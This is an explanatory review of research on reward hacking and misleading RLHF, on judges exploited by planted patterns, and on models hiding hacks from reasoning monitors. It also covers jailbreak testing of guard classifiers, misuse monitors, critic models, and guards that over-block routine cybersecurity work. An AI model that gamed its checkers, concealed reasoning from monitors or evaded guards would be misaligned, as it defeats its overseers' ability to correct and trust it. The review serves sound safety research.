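Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 student programmers. The readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. The programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

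The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One learned from human judgements of similar answers, and the other from the general preferences of users of a chatbot comparison site. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests people tended to write.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted before training | Wrong answers people accepted after training |
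|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns show people's conditional miss rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. People spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, so they had not become careless. The trained models' answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions, and their faulty programs were harder to read and passed more of the tests people wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

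But much of the effect in the story task may come from flaws in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, but the policy could still make its argument sound more convincing.

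Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer policy model, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut text from the stories again but kept the newer policy model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still did not rise while accuracy fell. The choice of policy model therefore mattered as well as the missing text.

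They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two systems. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem, because the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the programs' length. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original study's first author explained that judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

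The human results are still a fair record of how people judged the answers they saw, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give both models the text they need. They better fit the narrower conclusion that training makes wrong answers more persuasive when the checker cannot tell them from right ones and the policy has little chance of being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and expect this danger to be more plausible with future models. In their corrected experiment, though, the policy earned more reward by getting more answers right.

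## Which of the checker's mistakes will the worker learn to use?

The reward model in that corrected experiment must still have had flaws, but the policy did not learn to exploit them. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely only if the policy produces it and the checker rewards it. So even a serious flaw has no effect on training if none of the policy's outputs trigger it.

Testing a checker on a fixed set of answers may not reveal which of its mistakes the worker will learn to use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule compared each answer with the key, and a small language model gave a second opinion on the answers the rule rejected. With an off-the-shelf model, the policy's best average across six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone. They then trained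 the small model further to recognise correct answers. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, up from 49%, and its approvals were also right more often. But the policy learned to exploit this more accurate checker, and its best average fell to 55.6%. Both versions of the checker accepted various kinds of nonsense in direct tests, so the existence of flaws does not explain the difference.

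### The exposure score

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit first with a score they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

This is roughly how many times per step the policy earns a reward through the flaw at the start of training. The researchers measure the first share by sampling the untrained policy, and the second by giving the judge the pattern as an answer to 471 problems.

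In one of their runs, the judge was weak against two kinds of empty claim, neither of which contained an answer to the problem. With 256 responses per step, the figures were:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be right, promising a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Claim to be right, boasting about the method | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |

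The policy boasted more than three times as often as it promised a proof, so boasting earned more than twice as many rewards, even though a test of the judge alone would make the promised proof look like the biggest risk. Boasting rose sharply by step 60, but the promised proof never did in that run.

### Fourteen planted patterns and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems whose answers are whole numbers. Seven language models served as judges, one per run. The judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward for 300 training steps. A separate rule checked whether the answers were actually correct.

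The researchers tracked 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges, including stray symbols, random characters, bare verdicts and text disguised as instructions to the grader. The policy produced any of these by itself in only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses.

They therefore planted the patterns by first training the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by answers that contained the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so a pattern could be common in one version and rare in another while the judge's tolerance for it stayed the same.

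A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the judge tolerated most in six runs, and the one the policy produced most often in two. In five runs, it was neither the most tolerated nor the most often produced.

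The acceptance rate alone is still a fairly good guide to which patterns are at risk. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was no help, since predicting that less accurate judges would be exploited more would have been right only 38% of the time.

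The largest judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted a stray symbol as correct on 85% of problems and accepted almost nothing else. Before training, the researchers correctly predicted that the policy version with the fewest planted symbols would not exploit this mistake. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, as doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common in the main runs.

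Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the preparatory examples in these runs, much more than accidental contamination would probably supply. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the other more tolerated, and the more common one won all six times.

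The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The original policy's total exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all 14 patterns every time. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy learns to exploit when it already produces several of the patterns, but not how it comes to produce them. It also covers only one small policy, and the 12 exploited runs came from just three starting versions of it. Larger policies may find flaws that are not on any list prepared in advance.

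Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the wider problem with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a given model trait more common.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained policies separately on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns in both sets, so they were no more likely to accept them on hard problems.

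The cause lies in how training compares each response with the rest of its group, here eight responses to one problem. From the response's 1 or 0, the training procedure subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, an accepted response has an advantage of:

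√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

| Responses accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted response | Advantage of a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

Training reinforces an accepted exploit more strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only success in its group, than on an easy one, where several correct answers also succeed. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on the hard problems.

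A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in the group, so rejected attempts count too. The boast that succeeded 61% of the time was far above average on hard problems, but it would gain almost nothing on easy problems, where an ordinary response did just as well. This explains how some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare on the easy set.

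Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the difference, but Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit would still be worth about twice as much on hard problems if they only subtracted the average. Their two sets also drew on different mixes of source material, and they did not repeat the training with a single source.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models, with a program as the checker. The task was to work out a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains have a red car". Some models instead listed which trains were eastbound, and the program accepted the list because every label was right. Together, the models tested used this shortcut 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting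 and used it 84 times at its highest.

These counts come from finished models, so they don't show that group averages caused the shortcuts. Task difficulty may also have contributed, because a hard task leaves fewer ways to pass without a shortcut. But Helff and colleagues did confirm that the checker matters. They trained one copy of a model with the original checker and another with a version that renamed the trains before testing the rule. Shortcuts increased with the original checker but stayed near zero with the renaming version.

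### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first exploit. As that exploit makes up more of each group, the average acceptance rate moves towards the exploit's own. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then start to replace it, provided the policy still produces that pattern. In four of the six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern that the judge accepted more often lost at first. By the end of training, it had replaced the other pattern in three of those four runs. In the fourth, boasting stayed ahead because the policy had stopped promising proofs, which the judge accepted more often.

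The flaw the checker tolerates most can therefore still matter in a long training run. Fixing only the flaw that has already appeared may also achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In two further runs, they blocked the most tolerated pattern, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as it had originally.

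### How an exploit spreads from one prompt to another

A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward on one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a model small enough that the probability of every possible answer could be calculated. The model had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8, with a two-digit number. The checker was a program designed to accept the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem.

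Suppose the worker answers 11 to 7 × 8 and the checker accepts it. Training makes 11 more likely for 7 × 8 and, through the shared parameters, for other problems too. If the worker also answers 11 to 3 × 4 and the checker rejects it, training makes 11 less likely for both problems. Training therefore reinforces an error more strongly when the checker accepts it on many prompts than when the checker accepts it on only one and rejects it on the rest.

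The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The program always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so a conventional test would have shown the same error rate each time.

| | Accepted answers that are wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, the same wrong answer for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

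Training nearly eliminated wrong answers that differed from one another, even though the checker rewarded every one. When the wrong answers were all the same, their average share barely changed, and results varied widely between runs. With the learning rate tripled, so that each step changed the parameters more, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points when the wrong answers were identical and still fell when they differed. At the two highest learning rates, however, wrong answers became more common even when they differed.

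Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the model, so nothing learned on one problem could affect another. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference, which is strong evidence that the shared parameters had caused the effect.

They also derive a rough rule that other prompts make a wrong answer more common if the checker accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts answers overall. If the checker accepts half of the policy's 11s but only 40% of its answers overall, 11 becomes more common. Once the overall rate passes 50%, 11 starts to become less common. The rule leaves out other effects that are about as large, so it gives only a tendency. But it closely resembles the condition in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where a pattern's acceptance rate also had to exceed the average. A pattern's rate there is the share of 471 problems on which it works,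 so it measures how widely a judge tolerates that pattern.

A developer with time to fix only some of a checker's errors should therefore look first for mistakes that the policy repeats across prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors. One removed a wrong answer common to all the problems, and the other removed scattered errors. The policy was more accurate after the first repair than after the second, by 8 points at the normal learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. Most of the 8-point gap also appeared without shared parameters, so only the larger gap is good evidence that sharing parameters matters. The checker scored at least 97% after either repair, so its score would not have revealed the difference.

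The KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, can be counterproductive. When errors were scattered, a strong penalty preserved wrong answers that training would otherwise have removed, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Nobody has yet tested the rule on a full-sized language model, where a shared error would be the same kind of mistake rather than an identical number. Exploits do spread widely in such models, though. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses and to the written reasoning that preceded them, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

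### When training removes the evidence but not the behaviour

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is exploiting a checker, because the reasoning may include a plan to take a shortcut. Penalising such plans during training lowers the reward only for shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut, or by still taking it and leaving it out of the reasoning.

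*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

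The 61% describes wording, so it does not mean that openly discussed hacks fell by that much. If hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A checker that relied entirely on the reasoning would have missed at least 11.2% of the hacks before training and 36.4% afterwards, even though the wording alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

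Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The penalty probably had this effect because training had plenty of unmentioned hacks to reward. The exposure score shows that the model already left about one hack in nine out of its reasoning. Nobody had to plant these hacks, unlike the patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

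Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had reported the same danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model at OpenAI for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Google cites its own incident as a reason for not penalising its models for what they write in their reasoning.

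Developers can instead optimise a model's written instructions, which people can read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a method that repeatedly rewrites the instructions to earn more reward, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Both methods led to exploits of the checker in all three test settings. The optimised instructions often described the exploit explicitly, whereas models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning.

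## What does a classifier add when it guards a finished generator?

A guard classifier checks a chatbot that has already finished training. It can block an answer, but its decisions don't change the chatbot's parameters, so missing a harmful answer once does not make the chatbot more likely to give it again. Users who want dangerous information can still search for the classifier's errors by rewording a request until an answer gets through, and they can then reuse or share the wording. Researchers call such wording a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject.

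Users can also expose flaws that training never would, because they can steer a chatbot towards outputs it would hardly ever produce unprompted.

### Thresholds and rare events

A guard can read the request, the reply or the chatbot's activations, which are the numbers its network calculates while producing text. A guard on the request can stop harm before the chatbot writes anything, but has to predict what the reply would contain. A guard on the reply checks the actual content, but because most chatbots display text as they write it, it has to classify the reply before it is complete. Reading activations takes very little extra computation, because the chatbot calculates them anyway, but requires access to the model's internals.

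Each guard produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks the exchange. A lower threshold lets fewer harmful exchanges through but blocks more harmless ones.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A guard catches 95 of the harmful requests and also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000, so fewer than one in ten of its flags is right. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the guard catches 99 harmful requests but flags 1% of the harmless ones, it wrongly flags about 10,000, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The lower threshold catches four more harmful requests but causes about 9,000 more wrong refusals.

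How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. A thousand wrong flags in a million requests may be acceptable if each one only makes the chatbot decline a question, but not if each one closes the user's account.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their guards at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in five steps:

1. The researchers write rules, which they call a constitution, listing permitted and forbidden content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
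2. A language model without training in refusing harmful requests writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Language models and other software translate, rephrase and disguise these examples. A model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
4. One classifier trains on the requests and another on the replies, along with ordinary harmless text.
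5. The researchers try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that catches the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on wrong refusals.

After each piece of text, the reply classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system cannot undo a decision to stop, so in practice the highest estimate so far is what counts. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the reply stops at the second piece. But training only on the highest estimate can be unstable, because just one position in the text then receives a gradient. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture:

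p = (1 − ω) · current estimate + ω · highest estimate so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier starts with a stable objective and finishes with the one that matches how it will be used.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, and none obtained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grader, which was also a language model. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

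On a sample of the attackers' prompts, the chatbot gave harmful answers to about 14% with no classifier, 2% with the request classifier, and 0.5% with both the request and reply classifiers. The reply classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that the request classifier had missed.

A later version used smaller classifiers and more examples of harmless content, and its constitution covered chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks of kinds they had left out of its training data. The guarded chatbot blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. With the classifiers, the chatbot refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more computation.

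The unguarded chatbot failed on 86% of the jailbreaks and the guarded one on fewer than 5%, so the guards missed at most about 6% of the chatbot's failures (their conditional miss rate). Qwen2.5-72B missed a far larger share of errors when it marked mathematics. The guards' task is probably easier, because they only have to recognise dangerous subject matter, not judge whether the instructions would work.

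However, the human attackers had tested only the prototype. The version with few wrong refusals faced a fixed set of attacks, which is a much weaker test than facing people who adapt to the guard.

### Staged checks and activation probes

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on a system that uses less compute. They first had one classifier read each reply together with the request, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. This used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

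To save money, they then split the work into stages. A small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which made the decision. The small classifier could be wrong about much of what it flagged, because the larger one checked it again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers similar guards for Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures.

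Whether shared errors help or hurt depends on how two guards are combined. If either guard can block an exchange, harm gets through only when both miss it, so it helps if they miss different things. In a cascade, both stages have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it, so the system misses whatever either stage misses. Suppose that, out of the same 100 harmful requests, the first stage would miss one and the second would miss four. The cascade misses five if those errors don't overlap, but only four if the second stage would also miss the request the first one missed.

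In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

estimated probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per piece of text, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

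Training the probe was harder than one would expect from the formula, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one may turn dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight to the places where the probe's estimate of harm was highest, so it could score the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 consecutive pieces of text so that a single odd word would not trigger a block.

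The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a high score from one can partly offset a low score from the other.

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

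| System | Attempts by human testers | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

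The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in protection is less certain because the testers found few weaknesses. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The researchers also changed the target questions and the terms of the bounty between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

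Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the improved design accounts for much less of the difference than that comparison implies. At a rate of 0.05%, the classifier would refuse 500 of a million requests. Even if those included 95 of the 100 harmful requests in the earlier example, the other 405 refusals would be wrong.

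### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A wrong flag does less damage if the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a guard designed this way for Fable 5, which was the company's most capable generally available model when it launched in June 2026. When classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the system tells the user.

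Anthropic set the thresholds cautiously and reported that the guards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. It temporarily sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, whether or not they looked harmful. A topic is easier to recognise than a dangerous purpose, so a broad rule like this should miss fewer harmful questions.

In the company's tests, an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short initial test. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none.

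The 5% figure is an average, and the rate varies widely between users. On a help page, Anthropic warns people doing even routine cybersecurity work to expect the weaker model often. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, because the guards blocked some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

### Monitors that review what the model has done

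Some checks run after the reply and send suspicious conversations to people. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each of its conversations immediately after replying. The model has already processed the conversation, so this takes only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

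In a million conversations, 1% is about 10,000 wrong flags, so the assessment also gives each flag a priority for human review. The same model does the work and checks it, yet Zhang and colleagues report that this self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Their percentages don't count harm as missed if the stronger classifier also overlooks it.

Other monitors look for misconduct by the model itself. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team for studying the insides of models is working on these monitors because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary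 line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

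This resembles the cycle check in CycleGAN, where two networks trained together hid information in a map that looked ordinary to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful. They found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and confirmed their main case studies by other methods.

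### Could the guard and the chatbot share a blind spot?

The examples used to train a guard come largely from a language model, probably one from the same family as the chatbot. If models in that family rarely bring up some dangerous procedure unprompted, the guard's training data may contain no examples of it. The chatbot may still be able to explain the procedure once a user mentions it.

A direct test would train two guards on the same rules, one with examples from the chatbot's own model family and one with examples from people or an unrelated model, and compare what they miss. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues ran this test. The 95% result on unfamiliar jailbreaks shows that a guard can handle new forms of attack. But all those attacks used the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so they do not test whether the guard can detect a danger missing from its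 training examples.

The closest evidence compares guards with each other. Cunningham and colleagues used the probe and two separate classifiers to score about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, and measured how similarly each pair of guards ranked the exchanges by how suspicious they were. The probe and the better classifier agreed less than the two classifiers did, and combining the probe with that classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

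The researchers chose the best weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, which makes the results look better than they should, although equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier. All three guards had learned from similar data, and the probe's training labels came from another classifier based on Claude, so the probe's advantage probably came from reading activations instead of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* mentions a separate study in which probes also did better than language models against one type of disguised request.

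These comparisons don't measure how often a guard and its chatbot both fail on a danger that neither was trained on. The count of successful attacks also depends on language models that grade the answers, so it would omit any harmful answer they fail to recognise.

Some evidence suggests that a model family can find gaps in its own guards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated tester that the company built and compared with human bounty hunters who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that the tester uses Claude, and that it found more serious weaknesses than people did in 23 of 24 comparisons and equalled them in the other. A Claude model that could search for gaps was therefore able to find many that the guards'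 training examples had not closed. The comparison cannot show gaps that both Claude and the human testers missed.

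## Can a critic model find flaws that people and other models miss?

A guard classifier produces only a score, which can be used to block an answer, while a critic describes what is wrong with the answer. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. The critic wrote that files in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. A reader who would not have spotted this flaw can confirm it in a minute by running the code.

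### Real flaws and invented ones

A critic's recall is the share of real flaws it finds, and its precision is the share of its objections that are correct. A critic can usually raise its recall by objecting to more things, but more of its objections will then be wrong.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed. A reader working alone rejects 10 of the flawed answers and 4 of the sound ones, judging 86 correctly. A critic raises a real objection to 16 of the flawed answers and an invented one to 40 of the sound ones. Its recall is 80%, compared with the reader's 50%, but its precision is only 29% (16 of 56 objections). A reader who believes every objection judges 56 answers correctly, while one who checks them, accepts the 16 real ones and dismisses 36 of the 40 invented ones judges 92 correctly.

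An imprecise critic can therefore still help, but only a reader who can tell its real objections from its invented ones.

### Helping people find faults in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model.

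People who read a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more faults than people working alone. For summaries written by the same model that wrote the criticisms, people working alone found at least one fault in 54% of them, and people with the criticisms did so in 78%, so a model's criticisms can reveal faults in its own work. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to find fault with.

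People might have reported extra faults only because they accepted bad criticisms from the model. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, and later asked the same writers whether others had found it. People found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the help reduced precision only slightly. Most of the extra faults were minor, though, and people could do this task fairly well without a model.

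Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect a fault that it doesn't put into words. They had the model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a fault. The second used the model's written criticisms, after people had judged how valid and serious they were. The first method led to better choices despite the human checking in the second, and larger models didn't narrow the gap.

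The estimate must have contained information that the criticisms left out. This could be a fault that the model failed to describe, but Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could also be a writing style that often goes with faults. The gap reversed on addition and reading-comprehension questions, where the written criticisms did better than the estimate. Where the estimate does better, someone who reads only the criticism may approve an answer that the model rated as probably faulty.

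### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. It is hard to rank criticisms of a program when nobody knows what is wrong with it, so they created most of their training examples by adding bugs:

1. A programmer edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a reviewer would.
2. The programmer checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
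3. The programmer ranks several criticisms of the altered code, knowing which bug they should have found.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to earn a high reward.
5. In use, the system generates 28 criticisms and picks the one with the highest reward plus a bonus for each passage it criticises.

A larger bonus makes the criticism longer, which raises recall but also produces more invented bugs.

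The researchers compared CriticGPT with paid programmers, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters who didn't know which criticisms came from a model preferred CriticGPT's to the programmers' in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, and in more than 80% on inserted ones. People had already caught every naturally occurring bug once, so those bugs can't show whether CriticGPT finds ones that people miss. The inserted bugs are better evidence, and CriticGPT caught many more of them than the programmers did. But inserted bugs may differ from those that models produce themselves.

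CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When programmers edited its criticisms, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited criticisms covered more of the serious bugs than criticisms people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's alone, so the programmers helped mostly by removing bad comments.

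The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, the rating fell substantially in 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, it would have exposed faults in 6% of the whole set, the same rate as a second rating without criticism. The result does show that the critic was useful for choosing which answers to review again.

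### DeepSeekMath-V2 and checking the checker

People can't review every objection when a critic supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used another model to review the objections. Their system, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which proof-checking software can't read. The critic, called a verifier, lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong.

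Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its scores came to theirs. A verifier could therefore be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the fault. To prevent this, the researchers had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses too. They trained a second verifier to predict those grades by judging whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's grade. The average grade the second verifier gave the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the second verifier also supplied part of the reward, some of the rise could come from its own errors.

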